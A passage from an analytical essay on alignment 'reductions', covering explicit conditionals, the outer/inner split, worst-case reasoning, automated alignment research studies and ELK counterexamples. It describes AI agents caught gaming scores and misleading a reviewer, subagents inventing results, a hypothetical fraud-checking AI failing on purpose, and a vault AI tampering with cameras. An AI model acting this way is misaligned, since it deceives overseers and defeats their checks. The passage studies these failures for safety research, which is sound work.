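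*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The paper bounds the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than the error rate per step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the program applies one rule throughout the run, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to T rather than T², even without interaction.

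The earlier inequality is still correct. Foster and colleagues changed what counts as predicting well, which changed the loss. The improvement would have been much harder to find if Ross and Bagnell had said only that good prediction is "almost sufficient" for good driving.

### The parts of an explicit conditional

An alignment reduction must state seven things before anyone can test it. Wentworth's claim that inner alignment reduces to interpretability is a good one to write out this way, because he had already stated two assumptions and outlined a procedure.

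A reduction must first state how well the core problem has to be solved. In the driving example, "an error rate of 0.001" could refer to the situations the expert encounters or the ones the program encounters, and the guarantees differ by a factor of 100. A reduction to interpretability would need to state how often the tools can misidentify something inside an AI and still be good enough, and in what situations. Tools that work on an AI answering ordinary questions might not work on one planning something unfamiliar.

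A reduction must also state what would count as solving the original problem, because people may not notice which standard they are using. Carlsmith recalls that his early reading led him to picture solving alignment as building AI systems that we would happily give almost any amount of power. He now thinks this is the wrong standard to focus on. Someone who still used it would reject many good reductions because they don't lead to such systems.

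The form of the solution also matters, because the next step has to be able to use it. A program that predicts steering from images can be connected directly to the controls, but an accurate report on the habits of good drivers can't. Similarly, interpretability researchers might produce excellent diagrams of an AI's concepts, but Wentworth's plan requires something that engineers can plug into the AI's search process.

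A reduction must also state the procedure that turns this solution into one for the original problem. Wentworth's procedure is to find the search process, find the concept, and point the search process at the concept. This is only an outline, but it's enough for a critic to ask what happens if the AI has several search processes. Without any procedure, the claim is just that one problem seems relevant to another.

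A reduction should state how much accuracy is lost and how much extra the aligned system would cost. Suppose the tools identify 99% of concepts correctly. A target that involves one concept will be right 99% of the time, but if it involves 100 concepts and errors are independent, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. Christiano (2021) says in *My research methodology* that even after a good argument that the extra expense of an aligned system is bounded, it matters whether the system is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, and he expects that researchers will have to measure this. Developers might accept the smaller figure but would probably refuse the larger one.

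The list of remaining problems should distinguish work still to be done from facts that are only hoped to be true. Wentworth's plan leaves outer alignment as work to do, and it assumes that the AI has a suitable search process and that its concepts match ours. More research can complete the remaining work, but if the AI has no such search process, people need a different plan.

Finally, the author should describe an observation that would refute the claim, which means a case where the core problem is solved and the assumptions hold but the original problem remains unsolved. If researchers examine an AI and find no search process, they have shown that one of Wentworth's assumptions is false for that AI, but his conditional could still be true. To refute it, they would have to find the search process and the right concept, connect them as he proposes, and see the AI pursue something else.

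Put together, his claim might read:

> Suppose an AI has a search process that engineers can retarget and a concept of X that matches ours. If interpretability tools correctly identify both in a fraction p of situations, including unfamiliar ones, then connecting the search process to the concept gives an AI that pursues X in a fraction q of situations, at c times the usual cost. Someone would still have to choose X. An AI that meets these conditions and pursues something else would refute the claim.

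This is a reconstruction, and Wentworth gives no values for p, q or c, which would be unfair to expect in a short proposal. But the missing values show readers what they would have to find out before relying on the claim, and readers can ask whether q stays high when p falls from 1 to 0.99.

### Two hard problems for one

A conditional can be true but useless if the core problem is as hard as the original one. So a useful reduction must also meet a tractability condition: there should be some reason to think the core and remaining problems are together easier than the original.

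The split into outer and inner alignment shows why this is a separate condition. If developers find an objective that would be good to pursue (outer alignment) and train a model that pursues it (inner alignment), they get a desirable model. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the two parts, so there is little reason to doubt it.

Turner argues that both parts are extremely hard, and that each may be harder than the whole. Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds. We choose an objective that grades each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from it, and train the AI to care only about the grade. If some plan would impress this person without producing any diamonds, the AI will try to find it. To be safe, the objective would have to give the right grade to every plan that an AI much smarter than the grader could think of. Turner is 95% confident that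 such objectives will have inputs that get high grades for the wrong reasons.

Turner's evidence is that nobody has found a satisfactory objective even for simple tasks, such as making diamonds, or copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. He infers that much of the difficulty comes from requiring an objective to withstand a powerful search, whatever the task, rather than from the complexity of human values.

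Turner bases his argument about inner alignment on people, who have reward circuitry in their brains but don't care only about activating it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximize its activation. So human values arose in a system that was not inner-aligned to its rewards, and insisting on inner alignment excludes the only process known to have produced such values. Turner estimates that this is about one bit of evidence against splitting alignment into outer and inner problems, which would double the odds in favour of his view. That seems sensible, since AI systems learn differently from people.

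He thinks developers should use rewards to shape an AI's values, and that the rewards needn't describe those values. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, and it would be a mistake to judge the treats by asking what would happen if the dog cared only about lifting its paws.

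Turner also imagines a defender of the split, who argues that it separates what an AI should pursue from how to make it pursue that, and that developers control the reward function much more directly than the values an AI learns. The defender adds that an objective needn't be perfect, since some objectives are harder to exploit than others, and that rewarding good results has worked in practice, for example in chess. The defender also argues that AI needn't acquire values as people do, any more than planes need to flap their wings.

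Turner accepts the chess example but points out that chess has an exact rule for who wins. On imperfect objectives, he replies that small differences in safety won't matter once a very capable AI is searching for flaws.

Much of this dispute is about the standard for outer alignment. In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano describes the first step as finding an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", though ideally exactly. Turner's argument is persuasive against the exact version. The weaker version may be much easier, but then the conditional no longer follows from the definitions. Its defenders would have to show that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong objective still does acceptably well. The imagined defender doesn't offer such a bound on the loss, like T²ε.

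Turner hasn't shown that the split makes alignment harder than it needs to be, though. To show that, he would need an easier route, and he says he has no complete scheme to replace the split. His approach depends on understanding how training shapes an AI's values, and he doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of this in time. At most, he has shown that developers shouldn't assume that solving the two parts is the easiest way to solve alignment.

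### Signs that a core problem is tractable

A problem is more likely to be tractable if it is stated exactly, because people can then recognise a solution and build on each other's attempts. It also helps if somebody has already solved special cases, particularly ones that contain the main difficulty, and if the problem belongs to a field with methods for it. Prediction met all these conditions before anyone used it for imitation learning. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to work with whatever supervised learning algorithm people already had.

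The diamond and strawberry problems are special cases of outer alignment, so failure to solve them is evidence against its tractability. That evidence is weaker if few people tried, or if they were trying to meet a standard that nobody needs. Success on an easy special case can also mislead. We can specify a good objective for chess, but a critic can reasonably object that chess leaves out the difficult part, which is grading plans in a world without exact rules.

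None of this evidence is conclusive. 3-SAT has an exact statement, easy special cases and a large field devoted to it, yet nobody knows a fast algorithm that works on every instance.

Christiano thinks people surprisingly often either solve problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics or come to see clearly why they can't, and he hopes that avoiding the worst failures of alignment is a similar problem. In 2021, he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of such a failure. He says his optimism comes largely from intuitions, and he counts the "incredibly imprecise" problem statement as a reason for doubt. His argument is a reason to try, but a single solved special case of the right kind would be better evidence.

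### How doubts multiply

A reduction claim may be implausible even if every part of it is plausible. Suppose it depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such assumptions, it is about 35%. Being 90% confident in all five together requires being about 98% confident in each.

If five assumptions are each 90% likely and independent, the chance that all of them are true is 59%. That chance rises to 90% if they always hold or fail together, and falls to 50% if no two ever fail at once. Assumptions about AI often have something in common. For instance, several might depend on future systems resembling current ones. In that case 59% is probably too low, but a single surprise could make most of the assumptions false at once.

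This arithmetic can penalize authors for stating their assumptions. Wentworth states two assumptions and Armstrong states none, but that doesn't make Armstrong's claim more likely to be true, because a claim depends on its unstated assumptions too. Splitting one assumption into three also doesn't make a claim less certain, provided that readers give each of the three a higher probability. A fair comparison would start by listing the assumptions of both claims at about the same level of detail.

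A low result isn't necessarily a reason to give up, either. The 59% is the chance that all the assumptions hold as stated, and researchers may be able to repair the plan if one fails. They can also use the list to decide what to investigate. If four assumptions are at 98% and one is at 60%, the chance that all five hold is about 55%. Becoming certain of the weakest would raise that to 92%, while becoming certain of any other would raise it only to 56%.

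### Is it too early for this?

Someone might object that alignment researchers don't yet understand their problems well enough to write such statements. If they fix their definitions too soon, they may solve a precise problem that nobody has. Cryptography seems to support this objection. Christiano writes that the method at the beginning of modern cryptography could be described as "Tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret". These stories turned into formal definitions of security only gradually. Researchers studying zero-knowledge proofs also worked with intuitive ideas of cheating and learning before they could define them.

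This is a good reply to anyone who demands a theorem, but it doesn't show that alignment is on the same path. The informal stage ended well in cryptography, but there may be other fields where it never ended. Christiano points out that most areas of theoretical computer science move past this stage quickly. He thinks this is partly a matter of taste, and that his approach to alignment may not be taking unusually long, given how few people have taken it.

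His own method also shows how much precision is possible at an early stage. He says that failure stories become easier to tell as a proposed algorithm becomes more concrete. Detail can also reveal that a story doesn't work. In one of his stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it at a very low level, but he then noticed that the AI couldn't do this for a world that included its own computer. The difficulty came back only when he told a more complicated story in which the AI's model is partly low-level.

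A reader of Christiano's essay listed degrees of rigour, the strictest of which was an argument with explicit premises that are all concrete and very likely to be true. Christiano agreed that this was a further stage. He said that after failing for a while to find a story in which an algorithm goes wrong, one can try to write an argument that no such story exists. On this view, a convincing argument for a reduction comes late in the process.

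An explicit conditional states what the reduction is without arguing that it works, and most of it can be written in ordinary words. A researcher who doesn't know the loss can write "unknown", as Christiano in effect does when he leaves open whether alignment will multiply the cost by 1.01 or by 101. A researcher who can't yet say what form a solution to the core problem would take can state that too, so nobody has to commit to a definition that might turn out to be wrong.

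How vague a claim can be depends on how it is used. A researcher choosing what to think about next can reasonably follow a hunch that one problem is the key to another, and may do better by not making it precise. The claim must be more specific when it is offered as a reason for other people to stop working on the alternatives or to invest in a company, as with Armstrong's claim about value extrapolation. Those people can't check a hunch, and they need at least to know which parts of the conditional are still unspecified.

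## Must a reduction hold in the worst case, or is the typical case enough?

A standard for solving a core problem must specify whether the solution has to work in every case or only in most. A worst-case guarantee covers every case within the stated assumptions, including any that an adversary picks, while a typical-case guarantee covers most cases drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptographers can turn a typical-case solver for the discrete logarithm into a worst-case one, but nobody knows a general way to do this for AI systems.

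### Why aim at the worst case?

Christiano wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques that might prevent this depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how they change as they get larger. In *My research methodology*, he looks for a training method that would work however those facts turn out. He tests a method by asking whether anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI.

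This standard is much stricter, but he thinks it could make the research easier in three ways. Researchers can move faster, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. They can use simple or extreme toy cases, because a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. And they don't need to know what future AI will look like or when it will arrive, since they have already considered a wide range of possibilities.

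A reader objected that a worst-case solution has to survive every plausible story, and that nobody could check this without understanding how the method behaves. The reader also worried that methods that work on toy cases would fail on real ones. Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they have a method that is hard to break, which they are far from having. He seems right, but this means that speed and toy cases mainly help researchers reject bad methods, and help much less with confirming a good one.

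Christiano gives his search a 25–50% chance of success. He also suggests there is about a 50% chance that there are no big theoretical insights to find, in which case only empirical work would matter. He thinks a failed search would probably still turn up some simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable.

He holds this standard even though, in the discussion under the essay, he said he thought it much more likely than one of his critics did that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. He also doesn't expect every engineering problem to have a worst-case solution. If somebody asked for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, he would first ask why that should be possible. But he thinks programmers should be able to guarantee that unzipping a malicious file never makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send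 them to a stranger. Egregious misalignment seems to him more like the malicious file than the bridge.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris complains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse their different reasons for assuming the worst about AI. Mary Phuong suggested to him that there are two questions: when we should believe that things will go badly, and when we should work on the possibility that they will, whether or not we expect it.

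We might expect things to go badly because an adversary is looking for the worst outcome, or because most of the available outcomes are bad. A plan may also need many things to go right. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will become a data labeller and poison an AI's training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%.

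There are other reasons to work on bad cases that may never happen. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know that usually nobody does, because a system that is safe under this assumption is also safe under milder ones.

Effort may also do more good in bad cases. Suppose the chance of success, p, rises with progress in alignment along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. A small amount of progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good when p is 50%. So people who think disaster is unlikely should work on situations worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should work on situations better than they expect.

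These reasons call for different replies to someone who says a scenario is far-fetched. The cryptographer can agree and carry on. A person who claims that most outcomes are bad can't agree, and has to argue about how common the bad ones are. A person facing an adversary can agree that the scenario is very unusual, and reply that the adversary will find it anyway.

Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse facing an adversary with choosing from a bad set of options. A misaligned model is an adversary. If its overseers block ninety-nine of the hundred ways to get past them, it will use the remaining one, provided it can find it.

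Training adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score. It may produce a misaligned model because many high-scoring models are misaligned, but unlike an adversary, it does not specifically search for misaligned ones. The risk from training therefore depends on how common misaligned models are among those it might find. If half of them were misaligned, the chance of getting one would be 50%, and halving that share would halve the risk. By contrast, blocking half of a misaligned model's options might achieve nothing, because the model could choose one of the others.

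A reduction can therefore rest on a typical-case guarantee about what training produces, but it needs a worst-case guarantee about overseeing a model that may already be misaligned. It may be hard to find out how common misaligned models are. If they behave well whenever people test them, a developer could train 100 models and see all of them pass, whether none or all of them are misaligned.

### When a 1% failure rate is fatal

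Suppose a bank uses an AI to check payments for fraud. Over a year, criminals attempt a thousand fraudulent payments of £1,000 each and one of £1 billion, which would ruin the bank. In testing, the AI misses 1% of fraudulent payments.

If the AI misses payments at random, about ten of the small ones will get through, at a cost of £10,000, and there is a 1% chance that it misses the big one. The bank thinks that chance is too high, so it has the AI check every payment above £1 million three times and blocks the payment if any check raises an alarm. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the big payment is one in a million, which is low enough for a bank to accept.

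Now suppose the AI wants the billion-pound payment to go through. It can miss that payment and nine small ones and still have a failure rate of about 1%. Checking three times doesn't help, because the AI makes the same choice each time. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% doesn't help either, because the AI needs to miss only one payment in 1,001.

With the discrete logarithm, we could disguise the number we cared about as a random one, so an unreliable solver couldn't single it out. The bank can't disguise a payment of £1 billion as a payment of £1,000 and still have the AI check it properly.

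Failures can be correlated without being deliberate. The same model will tend to make the same mistakes in all three checks, so one in a million is probably too optimistic even for an AI that isn't trying to steal the money. The bank could estimate that correlation by testing the AI on large payments, but an AI that is choosing when to fail may also be able to recognise the tests.

### How strict is strict enough?

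The reader who listed degrees of rigour under Christiano's essay, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguished five standards for accepting an alignment method:

1. Naive: somebody can tell a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case: people have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
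4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that it won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

He expected many AI companies to adopt the naive standard in practice, and the better ones to adopt the typical-case standard. The typical-case standard would still be quite lax. A method with a 40% chance of catastrophe could meet it, since failure would not be the most likely outcome.

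He also pointed out that the worst-case standard depends on what counts as plausible. If almost anything does, the standard becomes ordinary paranoia, and if very little does, it becomes much like the typical-case standard. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He thought researchers could keep going until the most plausible failure story they could find was obviously absurd. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to rely on a reduction, who needs to know which failures its author dismissed as implausible.

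Turner, the critic of the split between outer and inner alignment, thinks worst-case reasoning often misleads researchers. Someone raises a speculative danger, and the others assume it is real and look for a method that avoids it. After several rounds of this, they are exploring a small, contorted part of the space of solutions and may have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner's example is an AI that gets good feedback for approaching diamonds. The feedback is consistent with an AI that wants diamonds, but also with one that wants good feedback and will manipulate people to get it. Researchers may conclude that simple training on feedback can't work and design something much more complicated. He conjectures that a model first trained to imitate human data won't understand its own training in detail, so the early feedback could attach to its concept of a diamond instead. He would rather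 investigate when that happens than assume it doesn't.

A defender of the method replied that researchers can still answer a speculative danger with an experiment. Turner accepted that he was criticising the method as he remembered people practising it, not the method at its best. They still disagreed about how much researchers can learn about far more capable systems from experiments on current ones, and the defender doubted that they can learn much.

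Turner's objection is strongest when the question is what training will produce. In his example, it matters how often training leads to an AI that wants good feedback, and experiments could help measure that. Experiments would be much less useful for showing that overseers could contain a very capable AI that already wanted good feedback and was looking for ways to get it.

### Aligning an AI that will do the rest

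In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a plan that amounts to a reduction of the hardest part of alignment. The company aimed to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. A team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the plan, describes this second stage as using the researcher "to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but other researchers have continued to work on the idea.

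The original problem is to align systems far more capable than people, and the core problem is to align one that is about as capable as a human researcher. The plan is attractive because people can still check much of what such a system does. Written out as a conditional, it might read:

Suppose an AI system that does alignment research is trustworthy, can do the research needed to align a somewhat more capable system, and produces results that people can check. Then people can use it to align that system and repeat the process with the new system as the researcher.

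Because the process repeats, doubts about each round multiply, just as doubts about separate assumptions do.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe three ways such a plan could fail. The AI could sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a solution, but they would at least know it. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that people go ahead with a misaligned system believing it is aligned. They argue that this last failure could happen without sabotage, because alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge.

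*Can we safely automate alignment research?* also treats evaluating the research as a problem even if the AI is not scheming. But it points out that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the empirical work of testing and improving evaluation methods. The plan could then help to meet one of its own conditions, although people would have to be able to trust that work too.

### Research with a score to improve

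The 2026 evidence about this reduction is typical-case evidence, because it comes from testing AI agents on a sample of research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to train a small open model to do better.

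Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours while reading one another's results. Each would propose a method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and submit it to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

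The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap that the agents closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For example, a model that goes from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalises neglecting any of them. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a benchmark with no improvement reduces the combined score to zero. This moves the measure slightly from the typical case towards the worst case, but each benchmark score is still an average over its questions.

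Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed 85% on average over several runs, while proposals by six human researchers closed 20% on average. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalize.

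The comparison with people was unequal. The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed something, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

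The experiment closest to OpenAI's plan had a weaker model align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

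This is an impressive result, but the two models are close in general capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The alignment score came from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the experiments with small models, Petri had been an independent test, which the agents' methods passed in almost every comparison. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so its 65% is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

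Chen and colleagues found that an AI researcher can often do the work, at least when it can use a good score to tell whether it is succeeding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Neither result shows that people could check research that has no such score. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with benchmarks partly for that reason, and contrast them with scalable oversight and ELK. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They first released the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the cases they tested much better.

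There is also a little evidence about trustworthiness. A monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result.

This cheating did about as much harm as the bank's random misses. A saboteur could do more damage while cheating much less often. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

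### Research without one

Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that tabular data has shifted away from the data a model usually receives. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

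The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves. But the agents gave up on these ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data, and wrote papers about negative results. In one case, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

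The agents could also get reviews from other AI systems, which pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. They ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems, but this agent used up its money in just over two days.

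Like Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI could do research, but they used open-ended questions and found that it could not. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They plan to repeat the study with newer models, which might do better.

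They learned less about whether the agents could be trusted. They found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. They also didn't test whether people can check research on questions nobody has answered. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise a bad answer. Someone reading an AI's solution to an open problem in alignment wouldn't have that advantage, and might miss the kind of error that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

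The two studies are compatible. Current agents seem to be good at improving a score and poor at deciding what would answer a question. The promise of the reduction therefore depends on how much alignment research people can turn into scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This would leave people with the difficult job of measuring failures that are new, rare or deliberately hidden. A benchmark for hidden failures would have to work even on a model that detects it is being tested.

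## How is a counterexample found, and what does failing to find one show?

A counterexample is a case that refutes a reduction claim. Researchers can look for one with the builder–breaker method, in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case where it fails. One researcher can play both parts. Christiano and colleagues demonstrate the method in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds.

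### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which contains a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery to keep robbers out. The AI's main part is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

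Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. If one of them ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake image, the video will still appear to show the diamond in place. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can tamper with. They would rather find out about the tampering from the predictor, which must represent it somewhere, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards.

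The first strategy is to attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that can use the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter in situations they fully understand, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when they can no longer follow what is happening.

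This amounts to a reduction claim. The original problem is to get true answers to any straightforward question that the predictor knows enough to answer. The core problem is to get true answers to questions people can check. To refute the claim, the breaker needs a reporter that answers all the checkable questions correctly and some of the others falsely.

To describe a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. People might have a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, while the predictor might have one for what is at each point in space. The builder hopes for a "direct translator", a reporter that searches those points for the diamond and tells people where it is. The breaker describes a "human simulator", a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from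 the actions and the predicted video alone.

The two reporters give identical answers in training because people reach the right conclusions on those examples. If somebody labels an example wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. But when a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

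Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the simulator, not that training would produce it. They don't think a real predictor would be a tidy Bayes net, but they see no reason why a method that works on a messy system should fail on a tidy one, so they count a failure on the tidy one against the method.

### Two more rounds

The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A watcher considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the watcher now gives the wrong answer in training, so the original counterexample no longer works.

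The breaker replies with a better simulator, which checks all 100 vulnerabilities. It applies human concepts as well as it can, so it detects vulnerability 9 and gives the same answers as the translator throughout training. But a very capable AI might exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator would miss that fact, even though the predictor had represented it.

The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues make the large concession that the assistants are honest and competent, but argue that the strategy can still fail. Training a network to predict well may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that leaves people understanding it. They compare a system that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, which might take far more compute to train. If the assistants have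 only enough compute to teach people part of what the predictor has learned, a reporter can simulate these better-informed people and still miss tampering that relies on the rest.

This last counterexample depends on a limit on computing power. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more computing power than training the same AI without it. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's contest, one reader asked whether ARC considered ELK solved without that limit. Another wanted to see a strategy that fails only because it makes the AI much less capable. The distinction matters because a counterexample can refute a reduction that stays within the limit without refuting one that uses much more computing power.

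In later rounds, the builder keeps the training data the same and penalises features that might distinguish a simulator from a translator. One proposal penalises slow reporters, since the simulator has to reason through a whole human view of the world while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The breaker answers that human reasoning may still be faster than translating from an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training data might make the translator faster.

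Another proposal compares a reporter's answers across similar situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people could have noticed it is probably a simulator. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some dishonest reporter could pass such checks, but called their argument for this "very far from watertight". So the breaker's case was much weaker in some rounds than in others. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

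### When should a counterexample count?

In the ELK game, the breaker has to show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. If the AI has swapped the diamond for a fake and correctly predicts the resulting video, it very likely represents the swap. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", answering that the diamond is in the room is a clear failure. A dispute about whether a chipped diamond is still the same diamond wouldn't count.

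Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They think they can manage without one as long as every strategy has counterexamples that nobody would argue about. If players started to disagree about whether the AI "really knew", that would be a sign of progress.

The builder can also challenge the story itself and ask for more detail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes doing this to his own failure stories, adding details to see whether a story still seems possible or contradicts something he knows. One of these stories concerned imitative generalization, a strategy for learning a model of the world that people can use. Developers search for a model that people find plausible and that lets them predict the same videos as the AI. People could then use that model to work out whether somebody has hacked the camera.

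In Christiano's story, the best model describes the world as atoms. The video can be computed directly from the simulated atoms, so any model that predicts it equally well must include them. To find out about the diamond, people would also need to know which atoms make it up. But including that information would make the model more complicated, and so lower its prior probability, without improving its predictions. If the information takes 1,000 bits to state and each bit halves the prior probability, including it would lower the model's score by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the search would leave it out.

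This story failed at first because the AI would have had to simulate its own computer. In Christiano's repaired version, the AI reasons about some things only roughly, with a model that is still lower-level than ours or alien to us. He concluded that this version could probably happen.

The repair worked because the failure requires only a model that predicts the videos without using our concepts. The impossible detail, exact atoms, was just an easy way to imagine such a model. If every version of a story contradicted the same fact about the world, the builder would have a good reply. Christiano says that in such cases he may add the fact to his list of assumptions and discard every story that violates it. A critic of the reduction can then attack the assumption directly.

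Christiano compares the search for counterexamples to the way theorists look for inputs on which an algorithm runs slowly. Theorists may also begin with a vague idea, such as two dense clusters of points joined by only two lines. They can then list every point and line, whereas nobody can list every detail of a story about the world. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

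### An objection that took years to matter

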